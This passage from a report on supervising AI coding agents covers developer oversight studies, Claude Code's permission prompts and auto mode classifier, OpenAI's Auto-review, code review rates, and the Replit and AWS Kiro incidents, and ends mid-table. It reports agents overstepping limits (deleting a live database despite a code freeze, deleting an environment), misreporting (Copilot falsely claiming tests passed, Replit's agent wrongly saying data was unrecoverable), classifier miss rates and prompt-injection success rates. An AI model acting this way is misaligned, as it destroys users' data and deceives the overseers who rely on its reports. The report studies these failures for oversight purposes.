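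Agents can also stop themselves. Claude Code paused to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it, and it asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. The table lists the most common reasons for these pauses and interruptions, as classified by Claude.

| Why the agent stopped | Share | Why people interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% | To supply missing technical context or a correction | 32% |
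| To gather test results or other diagnostic information | 21% | The agent was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| To request passwords or access | 12% | They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

When an agent offers a choice of approaches, it gives a planning decision back to the user. But asking often doesn't necessarily show good judgement, because the agent may ask needlessly or fail to ask when it should.

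To improve the timing of agents' questions, Shukla, Feng and colleagues (2026) built an agent, described in *Hedwig*, that uses a user's past approvals and refusals to learn when to ask. Of the 21 engineers they surveyed, 11 wanted an agent to check in at key milestones. In a demonstration, before adding a summary feature to a small program, the agent asked whether the new code should follow the program's existing pattern or use a simpler, different one.

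They then simulated a cautious user and had another AI model judge which of 11 proposed changes the coding agent should ask about. The model picked four. Hedwig asked about all four and two others, while Claude Code, given the same preferences as written rules, asked about only two of the four. For a simulated user who wanted few interruptions, Hedwig asked four unnecessary questions and Claude Code asked none. The test included few changes and no real users, so it mainly illustrates the trade-off between missing an important decision and interrupting the developer too often.

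### What developers say they do

Interviews can show work that session records miss, such as preparation. In the interviews that Dhanorkar and colleagues held in July and August 2025, the 17 developers described four kinds of oversight:

- **Control in advance.** One developer kept a list of things the agent must never delete.
- **Joint planning.** Another wrote the most important piece of code and had the agent build the rest around it.
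- **Monitoring.** Developers watched for signs of trouble, such as an unusually long run.
- **Review afterwards.** They read the changes, ran tests or tried the program.

The developers did little monitoring, perhaps because their small tasks finished quickly. Monitoring could also be unrewarding. One developer found that an agent that had gone off course did not recover when given the right information, so the developer would stop it, rewrite the prompt and start again. Many relied on the plan, assuming the agent would follow it. That makes good planning more valuable, but a developer who checks only the plan will miss any departure from it.

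*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) found more monitoring. Of the 203 agent users surveyed in August and September 2026, 57 percent said they watched the agent's output and intervened when needed. Practice may have changed in the intervening year, or people may describe an occasional glance as watching. The survey relies on self-reports, and the researchers discarded nearly two-thirds of the 583 submissions, many because respondents had rushed or failed attention checks.

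The survey nevertheless supports the idea that people keep control of planning. Only 34 percent of respondents gave agents high autonomy in planning, the lowest share for any activity, compared with 53 percent in testing. They intervened mostly to correct a misunderstanding of the task (65 percent), a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54 percent) or changes that went beyond the request (51 percent). Fewer mentioned stopping a risky command (34 percent).

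Differences between developers accounted for 28 percent of the variation in autonomy ratings, and differences between activities for only 2 percent. The remaining 70 percent includes cases where one developer trusts an agent with tests but not design while another does the reverse, so the type of work can still matter to individual developers. The results suggest that oversight will vary widely between developers at a company without a common policy.

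Anthropic argues that its models could handle more autonomy than users give them. The longest 0.1 percent of turns in Claude Code grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. The growth was steady and didn't jump with each new model, so both users' habits and the models' ability probably limited how long the agent worked. But better performance alone may not persuade users to grant more autonomy. When Wu and colleagues asked developers what would, 66 percent of the answers mentioned reliability, and 59 percent mentioned limits on what the agent could do, a clear view of its actions, or a way to undo them.

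Agents have improved since Anthropic collected its data, and how people share decisions with them may have changed too. Supervising agents was still hard work in the autumn of 2026. In the survey, 83 percent of respondents said agents had reduced their workload, but 63 percent found at least five of the ten listed supervision activities very or extremely demanding. Half said they sometimes approved code they did not fully understand because rewriting it would take too long.

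### How do people learn to supervise?

A developer who has written and repaired a lot of code can often spot a mistake in an agent's work. Beginners who let AI write their code may not gain that experience. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested this with 52 mostly junior developers who knew Python but had never used Trio, a library for programs that do several things at once. Each had 35 minutes to build two features with Trio. Half, chosen at random, could use an AI assistant that would write the correct code if asked. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

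The group with AI averaged 50 percent on the quiz, compared with 67 percent for the group without it. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors. The AI group finished the task only about two minutes sooner, a difference that could be due to chance. People without AI made more mistakes during the task, and Anthropic, which supported the study, suggests that they learned by fixing them.

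Results also varied with how people used the assistant:

| Use of the AI assistant | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions about the code | 2 | 86% | 24 minutes |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 minutes |
| Asked about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 minutes |
| Had it write everything | 4 | 39% | 19.5 minutes |
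| Started with questions, then had it write everything | 4 | 35% | 22 minutes |
| Relied on it to find and fix errors | 4 | 24% | 31 minutes |

These groups are tiny and the participants chose their own approach, so more curious people may simply have asked more questions. However, another randomized experiment, *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026), similarly found that people did substantially better on a later task if they had stayed engaged with the original one while AI helped them.

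The customer-support staff described earlier kept some of their extra speed when their assistant failed, which suggests that people can learn from AI. But they had dealt with similar questions for months, whereas the developers used an unfamiliar library once. The developers' quiz also came straight after the task, so it did not measure how much either group would remember later. The effect on learning could well be larger with an agent than with the chat assistant they used, because an agent leaves less for the developer to do.

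In *How does AI impact skill formation?*, Goedecke accepts that people learn less from a task when AI does it, but doubts that they necessarily learn less over a year. Someone who learns three-quarters as much from each task will learn as much overall by completing a third more tasks. In the trial, the AI users' quiz scores were about three-quarters of the other group's, but the time they saved would have allowed only about 9 percent more tasks. Goedecke blames the small saving partly on participants who retyped the AI's code by hand, and notes that the assistant ran on GPT-4o, already an old model. He calculates that without the retypers, the AI users were 25 percent faster, which would make the two groups' total learning roughly equal. However, he acknowledges that finishing more tasks may give someone broad knowledge of a program without the depth needed to find a difficult fault.

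Another reply is that supervisors need different skills from programmers. Dhanorkar and colleagues expect developers to spend less effort on the details of a programming language and more on design, criticism and review. The accountant in Anthropic's example can already direct an agent without knowing Python, and can tell from the totals when a reconciliation is wrong. If supervision mostly requires knowledge of the problem, people could learn to supervise through accounting or law as well as through programming.

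This works for mistakes that show up in the results, but the accountant would probably not notice if the program left payroll data where anyone could read it. Shen and Tamkin's quiz also mainly tested skills they thought supervision would need, such as finding errors and reading code, and those scores fell. Even experienced developers check less thoroughly outside their own field. In the sessions Huang and colleagues watched, nine people working in familiar areas reviewed every change the agent made. Three working on unfamiliar tasks let it lead the coding and mainly checked its decisions and whether the program worked.

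Developers can set aside time to learn. About half of Wu and colleagues' respondents said they sometimes worked without an agent to understand a problem deeply or practise a skill. Goedecke suggests that engineers may eventually need to spend a fifth of their time studying their own code, much as doctors take courses to keep up with medicine. Employers would have to pay for those hours, and a junior developer with a deadline may not feel free to take them. Asking the AI to explain its code takes less time. In the trial, people who did this took four and a half minutes longer than those who had the AI write everything.

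## Approving an agent's actions one by one: Claude Code's permission prompts

An agent that chooses its own commands can delete files, publish private code or change a live database faster than anyone could read the command. Anthropic first handled this risk in Claude Code with permission prompts, each of which asks the user to allow or refuse one action before it happens. During 2026 the company handed most of those decisions to a second AI model, though developers can still watch the agent and review its finished work.

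### Prompts, sandboxes and skipping permission

Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) explains that before the change, Claude Code by default asked for approval before every file edit and every shell command (a text instruction to the operating system). To fix the late reminders in the calendar program, the agent might ask to edit the scheduling file, run the tests, then do both again. The developer could stop a bad action before it did any harm, but had to stay at the keyboard because the agent sat idle until someone answered each prompt.

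A sandbox is an isolated environment in which the operating system restricts the files and websites that an agent's commands can reach. Because this limits the damage the agent can do, the agent can work inside the sandbox without asking for permission. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* reports that sandboxing cut the number of prompts by 84 percent in internal tests.

The main drawback of a sandbox is maintenance. Someone has to configure it for each new capability the agent needs, and a task that needs the network or the rest of the computer breaks the isolation, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. A sandbox also can't distinguish changes the developer wants from changes they don't, so commands in Claude Code's sandbox can still delete the folder the developer is working in.

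Users could also start Claude Code with the "--dangerously-skip-permissions" option, which turns off almost all the prompts. This takes no setup, but it offers almost no protection if the agent makes a mistake. Anthropic recommends it only in isolated environments, such as a container without internet access, where the agent can't damage the developer's computer.

Many people gave up some of the strict default's protection for convenience. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that a quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts off, though some of these may have run in isolated environments. In June 2026, almost half of active command-line users had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt. Many of these rules covered every program in a language such as Python, which in practice allows almost anything, because a Python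 program can delete files or send them elsewhere.

### Approval fatigue

People who kept the prompts rarely refused one. Anthropic first reported that users approved 93 percent of them, and by August 2026 the figure was 97 percent. Anthropic blames approval fatigue, in which people pay less attention to each request as they see more of them.

This worry is much older than AI agents. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge discussed industrial plants and aircraft in which machines did the routine work and people watched for faults. She cited research showing that even highly motivated people can't keep their attention on a display for more than about half an hour if very little happens on it. People are therefore bad at monitoring machines that rarely fail. An automatic alarm can detect faults instead, but Bainbridge pointed out that someone then has to notice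 when the alarm stops working.

Permission prompts require a response every time, unlike the work Bainbridge described, but responding can become a habit. If nearly every request is harmless, "yes" is nearly always the right answer, and reading the command seems like a waste of time.

Still, a high approval rate alone does not prove that people are careless. If one request in 1,000 is dangerous, a user who reads every command and never makes a mistake will approve 99.9 percent of requests. OpenAI's automatic reviewer for its own coding agent approves about 99 percent of the requests it receives, and boredom is not a plausible explanation. To measure how well people check, we would need to know what share of dangerous requests they refuse, but ordinary usage records don't show which requests were dangerous.

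Claude Code's users rejected 39 percent of the plans the agent presented, which Anthropic takes as a sign that people examine plans more closely than commands. That is probably true, but a plan also gives people more to disagree with. A developer may reject a plan for the calendar because they want the reminders to work differently, but they would have little reason to object to a command that runs the tests. So even a perfectly attentive user would reject far more plans than commands.

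### How auto mode decides

Anthropic released auto mode as a preview in March 2026. It lets most actions go ahead without a prompt and has an AI model, called the classifier, check the riskier ones. In outline, Claude Code handles each action in this order:

1. It applies the user's own rules. A rule can forbid an action, allow it or require a prompt. Auto mode suspends any rule broad enough to let the agent run whatever code it likes, but keeps narrow ones, such as permission to run a project's tests.
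2. It lets the agent read files and edit those in the project folder, with a few exceptions such as Claude Code's own settings. Developers can inspect and undo such edits with version control, which keeps earlier versions of the code.
3. It sends almost everything else to the classifier, including most shell commands, web requests and changes to files outside the project.

The classifier has to judge both how much harm an action could do and whether the user agreed to it. Suppose a developer asks the agent to "clean up old branches", which are separate lines of work on the same code. Anthropic wants the classifier to stop the agent from deleting branches on the shared server, because the developer may have meant only the copies on their own computer. To authorise a dangerous action, the user has to name the specific thing it affects.

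Users can also set limits in conversation, such as by telling the agent not to publish anything until they have looked at it. The classifier treats this as a reason to block an action, even one its standard rules would allow. A written rule is safer, though, because the classifier rereads the conversation each time, and a limit stated there can disappear when Claude Code condenses a long session.

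Anthropic hides the agent's explanations from the classifier because a persuasive one could lead the classifier to approve a bad action. In the original design, a fast first check flagged anything doubtful, and a slower second check reconsidered only the flagged actions. The first check alone would have blocked 8.5 percent of ordinary actions. Adding the second reduced that to 0.4 percent but also let through more of the dangerous actions.

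When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and usually tries a safer approach. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for permission, and auto mode resumes once the user approves an action. The user can also approve a blocked action from a list, switch modes or interrupt the agent at any time, as experienced users often do.

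Auto mode also encourages the agent to keep working without asking clarifying questions, unless the user's instructions call for them. The safety tests did not measure this effect, which might lead the agent to make some of the planning decisions that developers usually prefer to make themselves.

### Fifty-two cases of overreach

Before the launch, Anthropic tested auto mode on 10,000 ordinary actions from its employees' sessions and on 52 real cases in which the agent had tried to do something dangerous that the user had not authorised. Auto mode blocked 0.4 percent of the ordinary actions, or about 40. Most of these false alarms only required a retry. But auto mode missed 17 percent of the dangerous actions, or about nine.

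With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9 to 30 percent. Anywhere in that range, the classifier stopped most overreach of this kind but was far from perfect. The range is too wide to compare two versions of the classifier unless one is much better than the other.

The cases also leave out overreach that nobody noticed, because Anthropic collected them from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later. Anthropic used the same cases to choose between designs, which tends to make the chosen design look better than it would on new cases.

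In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but misclassified the action as one the user had consented to. For example, a user who asks the agent to tidy up a pull request has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no version whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks. It concluded that auto mode was a clear improvement for people who had been skipping the prompts, but arguably worse for anyone who carefully checked every action.

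*Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent test, found a significantly higher miss rate. It used tasks that left the limits of the user's permission deliberately unclear, so its rate probably overstates the risk in everyday work. It also identified a gap that doesn't depend on the choice of tasks. Auto mode lets the agent edit project files without review, and some of those edits can do harm. Version control makes a harmful edit easy to reverse, but someone has to notice it first.

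Anthropic later gave the classifier more information, such as whether the agent is sending code to a public or private destination. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested the change with artificial examples of harmful actions, some of which it never showed to Anthropic. The miss rate fell from 12 to 7 percent. Anthropic warns that these figures are not estimates of the miss rate in normal use, because Apollo designed the examples to find the classifier's weaknesses.

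### The same dangerous command, shown to people and software

None of these tests measured how well people do the job. For a comparison published in August 2026, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company and gave them coding work in a prepared environment. The testers knew they were taking part in a study but not what it measured. In each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran, and recorded whether the tester approved it.

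The testers stopped 13.6 percent of the dangerous commands (143 of 1,053), and auto mode stopped 89 percent of the same commands (937). The testers refused about 17 percent of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session but only about 5 percent of those after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed the same.

Adding a person to auto mode would have raised the share of commands stopped only from 89.0 to 89.6 percent. People stopped six commands that auto mode allowed, while auto mode stopped 800 that people allowed.

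Anthropic ran this study on its own product and had an interest in the result. It also chose what counted as dangerous, and a classifier may catch clearly dangerous commands more easily than the ambiguous ones it tends to miss. The 89 percent figure means little without a false alarm rate, since software that blocked everything would score 100 percent. The 0.4 percent figure from the earlier test suggests that auto mode was not refusing everything, but that test used an earlier version and different actions.

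The testers also had nothing of their own to lose. A developer whose unsaved work or customer data is at stake will probably read more carefully, so 13.6 percent is likely too low for people working on their own projects, though it is hard to say by how much. The real figure would have to be more than six times as high to match auto mode.

The decline during sessions fits Bainbridge's argument, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the figures compare different people. Those who got through 50 prompts may have been hastier from the start. A better test would give each tester several dangerous commands at random points, although they might become suspicious after the first.

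Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. An AI model rated the severity of any harm and judged whether the user had explicitly asked for the action. Serious harm the user had not requested, such as deleting records from a live database, appeared in 6.3 percent of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those with auto mode.

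Unlike the experiment, these sessions involved people's own work, but flagged sessions are not a random sample. Suppose 10,000 sessions in each mode include six with serious harm. If the safety systems flag 95 manual sessions and 250 auto mode sessions, including all six harmful ones in each mode, the rates of serious harm among flagged sessions will be 6.3 and 2.4 percent, even though both modes are equally safe. Users also chose their own mode, and those who kept manual approval may have been doing riskier work. The experiment is therefore better evidence that auto mode catches more, despite its artificial setting.

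### What each check is worth

A check that catches more dangerous actions is worth using only if the loss it prevents outweighs the time and delay it adds. This example uses invented costs and the catch rates from the experiment.

Suppose one request in 2,000 is dangerous and would do $2,000 of damage, so the expected loss is $1 per request. A developer who earns $72 an hour spends ten seconds on each prompt, which costs 20 cents, and the interruption and waiting cost another 10 cents. The classifier costs 1 cent per request in computing and delay. It also raises a false alarm on 0.4 percent of requests, and each false alarm costs 50 cents, which adds 0.2 cents per request.

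| Per request | Developer | Auto mode |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous commands stopped | 13.6% | 89% |
| Expected loss prevented | 13.6 cents | 89 cents |
| Cost of the check | 30 cents | 1.2 cents |
| Net value | −16.4 cents | +87.8 cents |

With these costs, the developer's check is worse than no check. It would pay for itself only if a dangerous action did more than about $4,400 of damage, or $12,000 once the catch rate had fallen to 5 percent. Auto mode's check pays for itself when the damage exceeds $27. If developers working on their own code caught four times as many dangerous commands as the testers did, their check would be worth 24 cents per request, still far less than auto mode's.

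Having the developer approve every request in addition to using auto mode is even harder to justify. In the experiment, people caught only six of the 1,053 dangerous commands after auto mode had let them through, so their approval would prevent about half a cent of loss per request. Each approval costs 30 cents, so it would be worthwhile only if the damage from a dangerous action exceeded about $105,000.

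Human review can be worth its cost when an engineer gives one important action full attention. Suppose a change to a live payment system has a 1 in 100 chance of being dangerous. Auto mode misses 11 percent of dangerous changes, and an engineer who spends five minutes on each change, at a cost of $6, catches four-fifths of the ones auto mode misses. The review is then worth its cost if the damage would exceed about $6,800, which it easily could in a payment failure. Consistent with this, Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the live systems that customers depend on.

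### Auto mode becomes the default

Anthropic made auto mode available to all Claude Code users in July 2026. From August 14, new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team subscriptions started in auto mode unless the user had chosen a different setting. On September 28, Anthropic extended this default to every plan and cloud provider, for sessions in a terminal or in the code editor VS Code. In late October, it began making auto mode the default in most of its other Claude apps for Pro, Max and Team subscribers.

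Anthropic kept manual prompts as the default for organisations it has set up to comply with HIPAA, the US health privacy law, and any administrator can turn auto mode off. Sessions that another program starts, with no user present, also begin in manual mode. Nobody can answer a prompt in these sessions, so Claude Code refuses any action that needs approval unless someone has allowed it in advance.

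The change probably adds a check for people who used to skip every prompt, but people who read each command carefully lose the chance to refuse it unless they switch back. The experiment suggests that auto mode is safer and less work for people who clicked "yes" out of habit. Anthropic reports that business customers who use auto mode complete about 25 percent more pull requests, but keen users may have adopted it first, so auto mode may not have caused the whole difference.

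### OpenAI's version

OpenAI added a similar feature, Auto-review, to its coding agent Codex in April 2026. Until then, users had to choose between frequent prompts and a mode called Full Access, which removed them. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) describes the same bad habits that Anthropic found. Some people turned the protection off, some allowed every command beginning with "python", and some approved commands they did not understand.

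Codex relies more on its sandbox than auto mode does. The agent works inside the sandbox without review, and a second AI agent reviews only its requests to act outside the sandbox. In an example based on use within OpenAI, 9,280 of 10,000 actions stayed inside the sandbox. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and refused seven. The agent found a safer way to continue after four of the refusals and stopped to ask the user after the other three. Manual approval would have interrupted the user 720 times.

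In OpenAI's tests, the Codex reviewer refused 90.3 percent of artificial cases of overreach. That is close to auto mode's results, but the companies used different cases, so the figures can't show which product is safer. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the Codex reviewer can read the agent's messages to the user and the output of its tools. Anthropic withheld both from its classifier because including them made it worse at catching overreach.

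Anthropic commissioned a comparison of how well the two products resist hostile instructions hidden in material the agent reads. None of 720 attempts succeeded against Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83 percent succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review. But even with auto mode off, only 0.09 percent succeeded against the Claude models, so the gap reflects the underlying models more than the two reviewers. Auto-review did seem to help OpenAI's model, since 19.03 percent of attempts succeeded in Full Access mode. OpenAI had released a newer version of Auto-review by the time Anthropic published the results.

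If the reviewer refuses three requests in a row, or ten of the last 50, Codex stops the agent's current turn. The user can approve one retry of a refused action, but the reviewer still checks it and can refuse again. The software can therefore block some actions that the user has approved, until the user changes the settings or runs the command by hand.

OpenAI warns that Auto-review does not guarantee security. Its testers found cases where the reviewer wrongly approved a command, and the reviewer never checks routine actions inside the sandbox. A model hiding its aims could also make a dangerous request look harmless. Someone therefore still has to notice when the reviewer fails, as Bainbridge warned about alarms. OpenAI tracks how often users override the reviewer and has people and AI systems search for dangerous actions that get past it.

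## Human review before code is merged and released

Permission prompts and auto mode check what an agent does while it works. Most software projects also check the finished code, first when someone proposes adding it and again when it is released to users. These later checks matter more now that developers approve fewer individual actions. But projects often merge agents' code with no recorded human review, and in two well-known incidents an agent changed a live system without going through any of these checks.

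### From pull request to release

Suppose an agent has fixed the late reminders in the calendar program. It opens a pull request that shows which lines it changed. The project's servers then run automated checks, called continuous integration (CI), which build the program, run its tests and scan the code for common faults. A reviewer reads the change and approves it or asks for corrections. After approval, someone merges the change into the main version of the code, and the company later releases that version, perhaps to a small share of users first.

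| Checkpoint | What it can catch | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Automated checks | Code that does not build, fails a test or contains a familiar kind of fault | Wrong reminders in a country that no test covers |
| Human review | A misunderstanding of what users wanted, or a needlessly complicated design | A small fault in a long change, especially if the reviewer is in a hurry |
| Merge | Edits that conflict with someone else's edits to the same lines | Two changes that merge cleanly but do not work together |
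| Staged release | Crashes that happen only with real users and real data | A fault that appears only when the clocks change, months later |

Besides finding faults, human review spreads knowledge of the code through a team and helps newcomers learn, as Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) point out in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*. An automated check would not provide these benefits even if it found every fault.

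Developers can also skip checks or ignore the results. *Are We All Using Agents the Same Way?* (Cynthia, Das and Roy, 2026) examined 9,427 pull requests that agents had written by August 2025 for projects on GitHub, and compared core developers, roughly the most active fifth, with everyone else. When the same person had assigned the task and merged the result, core developers merged 11.2 percent of the pull requests without running any automated checks, compared with 19.1 percent for other developers. Some of these projects may have had no checks to run.

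In one case, Copilot wrongly reported that all the tests were passing. After several more attempts, the developer merged the change with two checks still failing. Developers accepted about three-quarters of the merged pull requests without editing them, though many may have needed no edits.

### How often people review agents' code

Amplifying's *Coding Agents* (2026) covers 230 agent-written pull requests merged between May 7 and June 5, 2026, in public projects that belonged to an organisation or had at least ten stars. It found no human reviewer on GitHub for 44.3 percent of them. The last column below comes from a separate count of all the pull requests each agent opened.

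| Agent | Merged pull requests with a human reviewer | Median time to merge | Share of pull requests merged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor | 87.5% | 4.3 hours | 66.4% |
| GitHub Copilot | 78.3% | 43 minutes | 80.5% |
| Devin | 41.7% | 17 minutes | 61.3% |
| OpenAI Codex | 38.7% | 11 minutes | 87.1% |
| Jules | 37.5% | 1.2 hours | 43.3% |
| Claude Code | 33.3% | 25 minutes | 91.5% |

The sample averages only 38 pull requests for each of the six agents. At that size, a rate of 40 percent could be off by about 16 points in either direction, so the differences among the bottom four agents could easily be due to chance.

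GitHub also records only some human review. Amplifying does not count a pull request's author as a reviewer. *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (2026) explains that Copilot and Devin open pull requests from their own accounts, while Codex, Cursor and Claude Code use the account of the developer who launched them. A developer who launches Claude Code and reads its code carefully is therefore not counted as a reviewer, even though the same developer would be counted for approving Copilot's code. This may explain part of the gap between Copilot and Claude Code, but it cannot explain Cursor's high rate or Devin's low one. The data also leave out private company projects, where the rules may be stricter.

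The same problem affects merge rates. *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review* (2026) covers 33,596 agent pull requests from popular projects, most of them from the first half of 2025. Developers merged 82.6 percent of the Codex pull requests, with a median decision time of under an hour, and 43 percent of the Copilot pull requests, with a median of 13 hours. Codex users may have inspected the code before opening the pull request, so a quick merge is not necessarily careless.

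Results from a longer-running dataset are more reassuring. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues found that the share of merged agent pull requests with no human review fell from over 50 percent in mid-2025 to near the rate for human-written ones, about 14 percent, by early 2026. However, the developer who had launched the agent was the only person to examine 40.1 percent of agent pull requests, whereas 21.5 percent of human-written ones had no independent reviewer. Agents' code therefore gets less independent review than people's code if that developer counts as the author, but more if the developer counts as an independent reviewer.

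It is unclear whether the developer who asked an agent for code should be its only reviewer. The developer did not write the code, so reading it is a real check. But a developer who asked for the wrong thing is unlikely to notice the mistake when reviewing the result.

Human authors skip independent approval too. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) compares about 2,000 pull requests by agents and people that the same maintainers reviewed. Someone other than the author approved 35 percent of the agents' pull requests and 53 percent of the people's. Projects merged 12 percent of the agents' unapproved pull requests and 61 percent of the people's, a difference that arose mostly because human authors merged their own work. These figures imply that about 19 percent of the merged agent pull requests and about 36 percent of the merged human ones lacked independent approval.

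### Do reviewers still pay attention?

A recorded approval does not show how carefully someone read the code. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews of agents' pull requests. As reviewers gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and they wrote 22 percent fewer comments on specific lines. Approval of human-written pull requests in the same projects fell over the same period, so reviewers had not become more lenient in general. The agents' pull requests had not become smaller either.

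This looks like approval fatigue, but the agents might also have improved. A follow-up, *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026), controlled for calendar date and still found that approval rose with experience, though only among 65 percent of reviewers. Better agents would probably have raised approval among new and experienced reviewers alike, so improvement is unlikely to explain the whole rise. Reviewers may also have learned which tasks an agent does well, in which case some of the extra approvals were deserved. Knowing how many faults reviewers missed would help settle the question, but that number can't be worked out from approval rates and comments.

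These results may be consistent with the fall in unreviewed pull requests, because a project can review more of its agents' code while each reviewer spends less effort on it.

### Why faster coding moves the queue to review

GitLab (2026), which sells software for managing code projects, gives the example of a company that takes 281 days to deliver a change, of which 32 are spent coding. If agents halve the coding time, the company saves 16 days, or about 6 percent. Even if coding took no time at all, delivery would still take 249 days. In general, the share of delivery time saved is

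c × s

where c is coding's share of the total and s is the share of coding time that agents save. Here c is 11.4 percent and s is 50 percent.

This calculation assumes that every other stage takes as long as before. If agents also produce more changes, the wait for review gets longer. In the simplest queueing model, changes arrive at random and review times vary widely. The average time from submission to finished review is then

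W = 1/(μ − λ)

where μ is the number of changes reviewers can handle per day and λ is the number that arrive. If reviewers can handle ten a day and eight arrive, a change takes half a day on average. If 9.5 arrive, it takes two days, so 19 percent more code makes the delay four times as long. If more than ten arrive, the queue keeps growing until the team does something about it.

The team could add reviewers, reject more changes early or read each change less carefully. Reading less carefully is the easiest option, and the harm does not show in the delivery figures until something breaks. The reviewers in *Habituation at the Gate* may have done this, because they left fewer comments even though their reviews took much longer to arrive.

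In GitLab's April 2026 survey of 1,528 software professionals, 85 percent agreed that AI had moved the bottleneck from writing code to reviewing and validating it. *When AI writes the code, who reviews it?* (Boonstra, 2026) reports the same change in a team at Google. However, GitLab and Google both sell tools for this work, and people often agree with statements in surveys. Better evidence comes from Demirer, Musolff and Yang, who found that agents increased the amount of code far more than the number of releases.

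*Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) cites research in which most rejected agent pull requests were duplicates, failed their builds or tests, or lost their reviewer's interest. Software could filter out many of the duplicates and failures before anyone reads them.

### Replit's deleted database

Replit is an online service where users describe an app and an AI agent builds it. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, had been building an app there for nine days when the agent deleted the app's live database. SaaStr says the database held 1,206 records of executives and more than 1,196 company profiles.

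The agent could do this because the test and live versions of the app shared one database, and the agent had direct access to it. Lemkin had declared a code freeze and told the agent eleven times, in capital letters, to stop making changes. But the freeze was only an instruction in a chat. Nothing in Replit's system blocked the agent's commands or held them for a second person to review, as a pull request would have done with a code change.

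The agent then told Lemkin that the data could not be restored, but he later recovered it. He told Fortune (2025) that he would have challenged the agent's claim had he known then what he later learned. A user who relies on an agent to explain its own failure may give up on recoverable data.

Replit accepted responsibility. Its chief executive, Amjad Masad, said the deletion was "unacceptable and should never be possible" and promised a refund and an investigation, as NDTV reported. SaaStr wondered whether it was itself partly at fault for never suspecting that the two versions shared a database.

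Replit announced that it would separate test databases from live ones, make data easier to restore and add a mode in which the agent can only plan. According to Replit's current documentation, each published app gets its own live database. SaaStr welcomed the changes but noted that a planning mode still would not enforce a code freeze.

### The AWS outage linked to Kiro

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, had a 13-hour outage in December 2025, according to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*. The Financial Times reported in February 2026 that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make changes, and that Kiro had decided to "delete and re-create the environment" it was working on, according to CRN's *AWS Outage Was ‘Not AI’ Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms*.

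AWS normally required a second person to approve such changes. Employees cited in the Financial Times article *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December* said that AI tools had the same permissions as their operators, and that nobody else had to approve the changes in this case. Amazon told the newspaper that Kiro asks for authorisation by default, but that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected".

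Amazon denied that AI had caused the outage and blamed "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls". It said the same problem could occur with any developer tool or a manual change. The outage affected only Cost Explorer, a tool for tracking cloud spending, in one of 39 regions. Amazon said no customers had contacted it about the interruption.

Both accounts involve an engineer with too much access, so they conflict less than the headlines suggest. Amazon is right that a person with the same access could have deleted the same environment, but its explanation leaves open whether a competent engineer would have chosen to. According to The Decoder, one senior AWS employee called this outage and another reported one "small but entirely foreseeable". Amazon denies that the other incident affected AWS.

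Amazon called the outage user error, which put the responsibility on the person using the tool. But Amazon had built the agent, ran the affected service and had set the engineer's permissions, so unlike Lemkin, it could not blame an outside supplier.

Amazon later added safeguards, including mandatory peer review for access to production systems. This brought back a human check, though it applies to people as well as AI.

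### A disputed rule about senior engineers

A second dispute followed in March 2026, after several outages of Amazon's shopping site. The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* cites a Financial Times report that junior and mid-level engineers would now need a senior engineer's approval for AI-assisted changes.

Amazon denied reports of new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools. It said that none of the outages had involved code written by AI and only one had involved an AI tool. In that case, an engineer had followed bad advice that the tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki.

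There is better evidence that Amazon tightened its rules for important changes in general. An internal message announced temporary "controlled friction" for changes to the most important parts of the shopping site, which NDTV's report on the code safety reset says would last 90 days. *Millions of lost orders, website errors, and 'sharp edges'*, a summary of the internal documents, adds that some of the failures happened because a rule requiring two people to authorise changes was missing or bypassed. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that an early version of one document listed AI-assisted changes as a factor in the incidents, but that someone deleted the reference before the meeting.

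In an October memo to Amazon's engineers, *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer*, Terkowitz (2026) wrote that their work is best judged by its long-term outcomes. Terkowitz called counts of code changes and AI use deeply flawed measures, but said they still correlate well with results. Judging engineers by outcomes gives them a reason to care whether their code works after release, but it cannot stop a bad change at the point of release.

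### Five remedies compared

The incidents suggest several ways to prevent or limit such failures. The table shows how each might have applied.

| Remedy | Replit's database | The AWS outage |
|---|---|---|
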